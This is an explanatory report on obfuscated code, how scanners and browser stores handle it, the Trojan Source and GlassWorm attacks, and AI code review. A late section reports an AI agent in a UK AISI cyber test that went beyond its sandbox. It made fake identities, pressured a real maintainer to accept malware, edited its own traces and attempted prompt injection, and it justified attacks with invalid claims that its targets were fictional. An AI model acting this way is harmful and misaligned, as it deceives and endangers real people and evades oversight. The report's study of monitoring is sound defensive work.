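A scanner can flag a harmless package because it contains encoded code, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues give the example of @kittycad/lib, an npm package with more than 5,000 downloads a week that stores a piece of ordinary code as Base64. This embedded code was enough for a model to flag the package, much as the models in an earlier test had flagged a hidden "Hello, World!".

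The same tendency can produce a correct verdict for a poor reason. In a malicious package called regve, CASHEWS could not decode the hidden code, so it cut most of the encoded text and left a note that something was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash then raised its malice score from 0.3 to 0.9, although it had no new information about what the hidden code did. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that shortening alone would also get ai-sdk-ollama flagged, because the model would treat the visible signs of obfuscation as malicious. The scanner would still have to decode the attack to find out what it did.

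The CASHEWS test gives little sign that decoding reduces false alarms, although showing what is inside harmless packages should help clear them. After rewriting, the single-prompt scanner dropped three false alarms and raised four new ones. The scanners had little room to improve, since they had wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the large harmless files before rewriting.

That rate is far below the 62.5% for GPT-4.1 on obfuscated Python packages, but the two tests used different models and different kinds of harmless code. The large npm files came from real packages, and many were long because of bundling. In the Python test, the researchers had obfuscated every harmless package with a tool. The gap therefore does not show how much of the problem newer models have solved.

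SocketAI's instructions address part of this problem. They tell the model not to treat minified code, which is compressed to load faster, as obfuscated. They also ask for a separate obfuscation score, so the model can report that code is hard to read without calling it malicious. An operator could use that score to choose which packages to decode or test-run, although SocketAI's own threshold applies only to the malice score.

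## Refusing code that cannot be read

An operator can also reject unreadable code without working out what it does. Google and Mozilla do this with browser extensions, small programs that add features to Chrome and Firefox. Since 2021, several programming tools have rejected or flagged source code that contains certain invisible characters.

### Two bans on obfuscated extensions

Google announced in *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (Wagner, 2018) that the Chrome Web Store, which then offered more than 180,000 extensions, would no longer accept any with obfuscated code. The ban applied to new extensions immediately, and developers of existing ones had about three months to comply. Mozilla followed in 2019, promising in *Add-on Policy and Process Updates* to "err on the side of user security" when deciding whether to block an extension.

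Under Google's *Code Readability Requirements*, developers "must not obfuscate code or conceal functionality of their extension". Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* forbid obfuscated code and "code that hides the purpose of the functionality involved". Mozilla's ban also covers extensions that developers distribute outside its store, although extensions for businesses have separate rules.

Both companies allow minification, which shrinks code so that it loads faster. Google permits three forms: deleting spaces, line breaks and comments; shortening names; and combining files. Researchers would class the first two as layout obfuscation, so the stores accept some code that is hard to read. Google distinguishes minification from obfuscation mainly by technique, whereas Mozilla's *Source code submission* guide goes by purpose and counts code as obfuscated if someone has transformed it "in a way intended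 to make it difficult for a human to understand".

Mozilla accepts minified code only with the original source and instructions for rebuilding the extension. A reviewer rebuilds it, and the result must match the submitted extension exactly. Otherwise a malware author could submit harmless source code alongside an extension built from something else. Google is less strict. In *Question about Chrome Extension file naming and source maps*, the developer Jagadeesh Ch (2025) asked about leaving out the files that link minified code to its source. Oliver Dunk of Google replied that this was fine and called minification a common practice that the review team was prepared to handle.

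Allowing short, meaningless names probably weakens a monitor less than it used to, because renaming barely affected the newer agents that Honarvar and colleagues tested.

Wagner gave several reasons for Google's ban. More than 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions that Google blocked contained obfuscated code, and obfuscation made reviews much more complex. It also slowed extensions down and used more memory. Wagner added that obfuscation could not protect trade secrets from a determined rival, because an extension's JavaScript always runs on the user's computer.

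Google's ban on unreadable code covers anything an extension fetches, because the ban would achieve little if an extension could download such code after passing review. Mozilla forbids extensions from running any code from elsewhere, and forbids developers from hiding an extension's logic in downloaded data.

### How strong a sign of harm is obfuscation?

Google's 70% figure is the share of blocked extensions that were obfuscated. It does not show what share of obfuscated extensions were harmful, which a reviewer would need to know when judging one. The figure also combines malware with extensions that broke other rules, and covers only those Google caught. If reviewers were more suspicious of obfuscated extensions than of others, they would have caught more of them, and 70% would overstate the share of all harmful extensions that are obfuscated.

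Malware elsewhere is often readable. Only 11% of the malicious npm samples that Wyss and colleagues tested, for example, were obfuscated.

An illustrative example shows how to get from one share to the other. Suppose 1% of packages are harmful, and that 70% of harmful packages and 5% of harmless ones are obfuscated. Of 10,000 packages, 100 are harmful, and 70 of those are obfuscated. Of the 9,900 harmless packages, 495 are obfuscated. The chance that an obfuscated package is harmful is then

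70 / (70 + 495) ≈ 12%.

Obfuscation is strong evidence here, since it raises the chance that a package is harmful from 1% to 12%. But a registry that refused every obfuscated package would turn away seven harmless packages for each harmful one. It would still accept 30 harmful packages among the 9,435 readable ones, or about 0.3%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares. The next table keeps the share of harmful packages at 1% and changes the other two assumptions. All rows are illustrative, though 70% and 11% are based on the figures from Google and from Wyss and colleagues.

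| Harmful packages that are obfuscated | Harmless packages that are obfuscated | Obfuscated and harmful, per 10,000 | Obfuscated and harmless, per 10,000 | Share of obfuscated packages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| 70% | 5% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 70% | 20% | 70 | 1,980 | 3% |
| 11% | 5% | 11 | 495 | 2% |
| 11% | 20% | 11 | 1,980 | 0.6% |

In the last row, an obfuscated package is less likely to be harmful than an average one, because honest developers obfuscate more often than malware authors do. An operator therefore needs to measure both rates in the code it receives. Obfuscation is a more useful warning sign when it is distinguished from minification, as the stores do, because counting every minified file as obfuscated would put far more harmless packages in that group.

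Banning obfuscated code can make obfuscation stronger evidence that code is harmful. Once honest developers know the rule, most will stop obfuscating, so a larger share of the remaining obfuscated code will be harmful. Malware authors can comply too, but then they have to submit code that a monitor can read. Making them do so may be more useful than the ban's direct effect of catching obfuscated malware.

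### Code that looks different to a person and a compiler

Code can also be hard to review because a person sees something different from what the computer runs. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that invisible characters could cause this in 12 languages, including C, Python and JavaScript.

The characters belong to Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text. Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, because some documents mix English, which runs from left to right, with Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left. An editor applies them when it displays the text, but a compiler generally reads the characters in the order the file stores them. A reviewer might therefore see a check for administrator rights that the compiler treats as a comment and ignores. Boucher and Anderson also showed that two functions can appear to have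 the same name if one name contains a look-alike letter from another alphabet.

Software can easily find the direction characters, which people cannot see. Only nine are relevant, and each has its own number, so a scanner only has to compare every character in a file with a short list. It does not need to understand the program, so the theorems about predicting a program's behaviour do not limit this check.

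Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 companies and organisations and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. Nine committed to releasing a fix. By 2023, the responses included these:

| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Rejects code with unescaped direction characters |
| GCC, a compiler for C and other languages | Warns about misuse by default |
| LLVM, another compiler project | Added checks to a separate tool, to avoid slowing the compiler |
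| Java | Made no change, because its team considered this a problem for editors |
| Visual Studio Code, an editor | Makes direction characters and possible look-alikes visible |
| GitHub, a code host | Shows a warning and makes direction characters visible |
| GitLab, a code host | Makes direction characters and possible look-alikes visible |

The Java team's position was part of a wider disagreement. Some developers thought a compiler should only compile, and that separate tools should look for suspicious code. Others answered that compilers already warn about well-known dangers, and that a defence in the compiler protects everyone who uses it. Boucher and Anderson sided with the second group. Their case is strongest for code that nobody looks at, since a warning such as GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* helps only if someone opens the file and takes notice.

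The simplest rule would ban all direction characters, but this would make it harder to write comments in Arabic or Hebrew. Boucher and Anderson preferred to ban only those left unclosed, since a properly closed one in a comment cannot affect the surrounding code. In their short guide, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, they recommend that compilers flag unclosed direction characters and that editors make all direction characters visible.

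GitHub searched more than a billion changes made to public code in 2021 for unclosed direction characters and found them in 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false positives, many probably created by faulty programming tools. The other 1.2% used similar tricks, though not always to do harm. Some were ordinary JavaScript obfuscation.

These characters are poor evidence of harm by the measure used for obfuscated packages, because nearly every alarm was false. But a rule against them would have stopped only about seven changes in every million, and the programmers could have fixed most of those by deleting or closing a character. The characters were also rare in Rust's package registry, where the Rust team (2021) checked every version of every package ever published and found them in only five packages. Whether an operator can reasonably refuse a kind of code thus depends on how often the alarm is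 right, how much harmless code the rule would stop, and how easily programmers could fix that code.

### How researchers found GlassWorm

In October 2025, the security company Koi found malware hidden in extensions for Visual Studio Code. It named the malware GlassWorm because part of its code consisted of invisible characters. These stored a program in what looked like empty space, unlike the characters in Trojan Source, which reorder visible text.

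Koi first noticed the malware because of how one extension behaved. According to heise's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions*, version 1.8.3 of CodeJoy, which offered ordinary tools for programmers, started making network connections unrelated to its features. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that Koi's automated system flagged this behaviour. By then the malware was spreading by itself, using stolen passwords and access keys to publish more infected software, and Koi counted 35,800 installations of infected extensions.

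Koi said that static analysis tools could not detect the hidden code either, but they could have with the right rules. Makari, of the security company Aikido, writes in *Glassworm Is Back* (2026) that the company had already found malicious npm packages using invisible characters in March 2025. Invisible text also does nothing until visible code decodes it. When a new wave of attacks hit GitHub in March 2026, Makari searched the site for the decoding code and found at least 151 affected repositories, not counting the many that had already been deleted.

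The attackers had surrounded the hidden code with believable small changes, such as bug fixes and documentation updates. Makari suspects that they used AI, since writing so many changes to suit different projects by hand would have taken too much work. Aikido sells a scanner for such attacks, so it has an interest in describing them as hard to catch by eye. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* reports that by 16 March the attackers had also infected two previously clean packages, which together had about 135,000 downloads a month.

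In the 2025 attacks, the hidden code downloaded another program that was apparently encrypted, and the key arrived with the server's reply. A monitor that read only the extension could not have known what that program would do, even after decoding the invisible text. But a rule against long runs of invisible characters would have stopped the extension.

Such a rule needs some care, because the characters GlassWorm used also have legitimate uses, such as choosing between two versions of an emoji. One or two in a file may be harmless, but a run long enough to store a program has no ordinary use in source code.

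Warnings alone did not stop the campaign. GitHub (2025) began warning users about hidden text in May 2025, but the attackers had turned to GitHub repositories by the end of October, and the larger wave followed in March 2026. In its announcement, GitHub noted that such text can cause code to be misinterpreted "especially by AI", since a language model receives the stored characters and may act on text that a person cannot see. But the warning appears on GitHub's website, and someone who installs a package automatically may never see it.

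After the first attacks, Open VSX, one of the two affected marketplaces, began scanning extensions when developers publish them, according to Techzine, but the threat continued. In October 2026, Boychenko reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* that two malicious themes linked to GlassWorm had reached thousands of installations across both marketplaces. A theme normally changes only an editor's appearance.

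### What refusal costs honest developers

Developers who sell extensions may not want competitors to read their code. Ilia P (2023), in *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users*, asked Google why it could not review a readable version and then obfuscate the one it gave to users. In a Mozilla forum discussion, *We will no longer accept extensions that contain obfuscated code*, one developer planned to look for another platform if the ban exposed all extension code. Someone replied that obfuscation is easy to reverse, but another participant doubted this was true of 5,000 lines of code.

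Google's own reasons contain a similar tension, since Wagner argued both that obfuscation offers weak protection and that it makes review much harder. Both can be true because a competitor may spend weeks on one valuable program, whereas a reviewer has many extensions to check and little time for each. As AI models get better at deobfuscation, obfuscation should protect honest developers less and hinder reviewers less.

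Ilia P's proposal would often be technically possible. Mozilla already rebuilds minified extensions from their source and compares the results, and it could check an obfuscated extension the same way if the obfuscation tool always produced the same output. But only the reviewers would have a readable copy. Under the present ban, independent researchers can also examine the extension that people install, and may catch what the reviewers miss.

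Compliance also takes work. A developer who submits minified code to Mozilla has to supply matching source code for every version, list the exact tools used and make sure a reviewer can reproduce the extension exactly. The minification tools must be open source and run on the reviewer's own computer, which rules out commercial and web-based ones. Missing information can delay approval or get an extension taken down.

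Reviewers can also apply a rule wrongly or explain it badly. In *I keep getting rejected b/c of obfuscated code*, a developer of extensions for the streaming site Twitch complained of three rejections. The developer accepted the first two as justified but said the files rejected the third time were only minified. Complaints like these show the kinds of problems a ban causes, but not their total extent.

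Still, refusing code as unreadable is milder than declaring it malicious, because the developer can usually submit a clearer version, whereas a false accusation can damage their reputation. A store that explains this difference can reasonably apply a stricter rule than a scanner that labels every flagged package as malware.

### Stricter rules for an organisation's own agents

Most of these drawbacks disappear when an organisation reviews code from its own AI agents. An agent has no trade secrets to protect from its operator, and it cannot take its work to another store. If a monitor refuses an unreadable file, the agent can usually rewrite it in minutes. A public registry has less control because its code comes from strangers, who may have good reasons for submitting unreadable code and may leave if the rules are too demanding.

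Now suppose an organisation's agents submit 10,000 changes, of which one is harmful and obfuscated, and ten are harmless but contain obfuscated code. Only one refusal in 11 would stop any harm, a worse rate than in the first package example. But the other ten would waste only some computing time and perhaps cause a few minutes' delay, so even a small chance of preventing serious damage could justify the rule.

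The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, sets stricter rules for itself than its code host does. In 2025, a contributor replaced an ordinary letter with a different Unicode character that looks identical. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) that the swap was impossible to see, and Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue* quotes him as saying that no human reviewer or automatic test noticed it. Such a swap in a web address could send users to a different site.

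GitHub's new warning about hidden text did not help, because the letter was visible. The curl team therefore added an automatic check of every file in the project. The check is practical because most of curl's files use only basic English characters, so exceptions are rare. GitHub could not apply such a strict rule to every project it hosts, because they use many human languages. Curl's contributors are people, but an operator could run the same check on code from AI agents.

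An operator could also restrict agents to languages that its monitor reads well. Strong agents often used a Python program to generate their Brainfuck code. If a task requires a language like that, the operator could follow Mozilla's rule for machine-generated code by requiring the Python program, running it independently and checking that its output matches the submitted code. The monitor would then only have to review the Python.

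Packages that agents install from outside the organisation are harder to control because strangers write them. An organisation that refused all minified or compiled code might have to do without much useful software. It could instead allow packages that it can rebuild from readable source, and run the rest only in a sandbox without access to passwords or important files.

A rule against unreadable code also doesn't stop an agent from hiding a deliberate flaw in code that looks ordinary. Routine developer changes led Zhu and colleagues' agents to miss known flaws, and all of those changes could comply with both browser stores' rules.

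## Two incidents in 2026: an agent's hidden malware and an AI reviewer's approval

In July 2026, an AI agent hid malware in a proposed change to a public software project, and a person rejected it. In November, an AI reviewer at the company behind the to-do list app Todoist approved an attacker's changes. The chief executive's explanation for the approval did not involve unreadable code.

### An attack on a real open-source project

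The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced AI models can do. Its tools include the cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an evaluation in which some agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations.

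AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
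|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of these actions were part of one effort by an agent running Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours. The project was unrelated to the test, but its name shared a keyword with the test's fictional scenario.

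The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had not specifically told it to avoid this or to limit what it did online. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to solve the challenge and kept looking for another way in. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

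The permissive conditions matter when judging how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, because AISI says they do not reflect how the public uses such models. For Mythos 5 the difference is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic supplies the model to invited customers without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

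### How the attack failed

A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. The agent used its account to deny the accusation, and its fake supporters did not change the maintainer's mind. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only inside an isolated environment, a precaution dynamic analysis also relies on.

The maintainer had some advantages over many of the monitors in the experiments. The change came from a stranger, which was a natural reason for suspicion. The maintainer could also refuse it without working out everything it did, whereas the agent needed approval to succeed. The case shows that concealment can fail against a reader who is free to refuse, but it is weak evidence about how well people understand concealed code in general, because AISI's summary does not explain what gave the code away.

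AISI warned that some of the attempts had come close to succeeding, and that alert people, not technical safeguards, had stopped them. It did not treat this as proof that human review is enough. A maintainer who was tired or grateful for free help might have decided differently.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The misbehaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and has since started to introduce one that can block actions as they happen.

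The incident therefore cannot show whether an AI monitor would have understood the hidden code. As with GlassWorm, investigators first noticed unexpected network activity, not the code.

The agent also tried prompt injection, placing malicious instructions where it expected automated systems to find and follow them. Unlike obfuscation, this can work even when an AI system fully understands the text, because the system obeys instructions it should only inspect. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the agents' actions.

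### What the agent's reasoning could tell a monitor

Some monitors read an agent's reasoning as well as its code, which might help when the code is hard to follow, but later research from AISI gives a reason for caution. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation and examined how the model justified its actions.

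Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

A monitor could therefore find a harmful change accompanied by a reassuring explanation. If it believed the agent's claim that everyone involved was fictional, clear code would not help much. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

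These experiments were simulations, so a model that believed its targets were simulated was right. The original incident is stronger evidence that an agent can act on such a belief even when the belief is false. AISI said in August that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Data theft that looked like ordinary work

The attack on Todoist began with a developer's access. According to the company's notice, quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026), the attacker used "a stolen credential associated with our version control system". A version control system stores a company's code and records every change to it.

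According to *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d'utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026), the attacker first used the credential at 14:04 UTC on 22 November, and altered automated workflows in three code repositories to collect more credentials. At 06:06 the next morning, the attacker obtained one with administrative power over the system staff use to sign in. By 09:08 the attacker could query Todoist's databases, and shortly before 13:00 downloaded a file covering about 6% of users. The file held email addresses, account creation dates and hashes (scrambled copies) of old passwords.

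Todoist said it had found no changes to its application code. The attacker could still have submitted harmful changes to workflows, which are not part of the app. Workflows are instructions that a development system follows automatically, for example to test or publish new code, and they often need credentials. A monitor that checked only the app's code would have missed the attack.

Todoist's AI reviewer did see the changes. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026) reports what the chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, wrote on X on 28 and 29 November. He said that the reviewer had handled the attacker's pull requests "like completely normal PRs", and that a junior developer would have raised the alarm. The reviewer combined several models, which he described as some of the best available, and he believed that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was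 among them.

None of these accounts describes the attacker's code as obfuscated, encoded or written in a rare language. It may have been, but if Salihefendić is right that a junior developer would have noticed the theft, the code cannot have been very hard to read.

An alarm at this stage could have been valuable, because about 16 hours passed between the attacker's first use of the stolen credential and the theft of administrative access. The first warning came at 17:01 UTC on 23 November, when Todoist's monitoring detected an unexpected administrator account. The attacker had by then been active for almost 27 hours. This alarm, like AISI's, came from activity on the company's systems and did not depend on anyone understanding the code.

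### Missing instructions and a trusted account

Salihefendić said his team had not given the reviewer enough instructions to look for data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. Todoist added a check for this on the evening of 24 November, the day after it found the intruder. Salihefendić also said the reviewer was not the root flaw, because the pull requests came from the account of a trusted developer whom the attackers had already hacked.

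The first explanation fits the large gap in detection between SocketAI and IntelGuard, two npm scanners that ran on the same model. SocketAI's instructions include checking where each file sends data, but a reviewer that looks mainly for bugs may have no reason to check this, since code can steal data without having any bugs.

Salihefendić said that the improved reviewer now detects exfiltration attempts, though models would not do so "out of the box". Faisal's article gives no figures for how many attempts the new check catches or how many harmless changes it flags. Recognising an attack after someone has pointed it out is also much easier than finding a new one. Salihefendić has a stake in the explanation because the company had already acted on it, although he volunteered an embarrassing failure.

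His second explanation could mean two things. The stolen account certainly let the attacker submit changes from inside the company. The developer's name might also have made the AI reviewer more lenient, but Salihefendić's posts, as Faisal reports them, do not establish this. If the name had no effect on the review, better protection of developers' accounts would have prevented the attack without making the reviewer any better at judging code.

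Todoist could separate the effects of instructions and trust by giving the reviewer the same harmful changes with and without the new instructions, each time from both a familiar and an unfamiliar account. The test would also need harmless workflow changes that handle credentials, because a reviewer that flagged every workflow change handling credentials would catch the theft but obstruct normal work.

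The password manager company 1Password suffered a similar attack that month. It said that an attacker had gained access to an employee's corporate GitHub account and used it to push malicious code to backend services (1Password, 2026). The code downloaded customer account information, but the attacker did not reach customers' stored passwords. An organisation that closely checks only outsiders' code remains exposed to attacks through employees' accounts.

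The same applies to an organisation's own AI agents. An agent usually works through an approved account, so its changes look like a colleague's. A monitor that treats the account as evidence of good intentions would be least careful with the agent's code, which is the code it was meant to check.

### Comparing the incidents

The two cases produced opposite results from what a simple theory of obfuscation would predict.

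| | AISI incident | Todoist breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted the changes | An AI agent using fake identities | An attacker using a developer's account |
| Was the harmful code concealed? | Yes | Not according to the published accounts |
| Who reviewed it | A human maintainer | An AI reviewer |
| Result of the review | Refused | Passed |
| First alarm inside the organisation | Unusual network traffic | An unexpected administrator account |

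The cases differ in the reviewer, the account, the code and probably the reviewer's instructions, so nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome or conclude that people review code better than AI models do. The maintainer might have approved the same malware from a trusted colleague, and Todoist's reviewer might have flagged the workflow changes if someone had asked it to look for theft.

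The cases also don't show that concealment makes little difference. Controlled experiments, such as those in which Zhu and colleagues' agents missed known flaws after ordinary rewrites, are much better evidence on that question because the researchers changed only how the code was written. In the Todoist case, a monitor failed when there was no sign of concealment, and decoding or simplifying the code would not have supplied the missing instruction.

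### Why two incidents cannot give a rate

Calculating a monitor's false negative rate requires the total number of harmful changes it received, which neither incident reveals. Public reports omit most attacks that reviewers stop and all attacks that nobody has discovered. The public record of the Todoist breach could look the same whether AI reviewers stopped 99% of harmful changes in November or 1%.

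We also can't estimate a detection rate from the maintainer's success, because someone who missed half of all concealed malware would still have an even chance of catching any particular attempt.

AISI's evaluation has a known total of 122 runs, but it measures how often agents misbehaved, not how often reviewers failed. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs (8%), but the rate differed greatly between models, and Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). These rates apply only to these two challenges under these conditions. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

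Organisations can look for weaknesses in their monitors without waiting for an incident. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.
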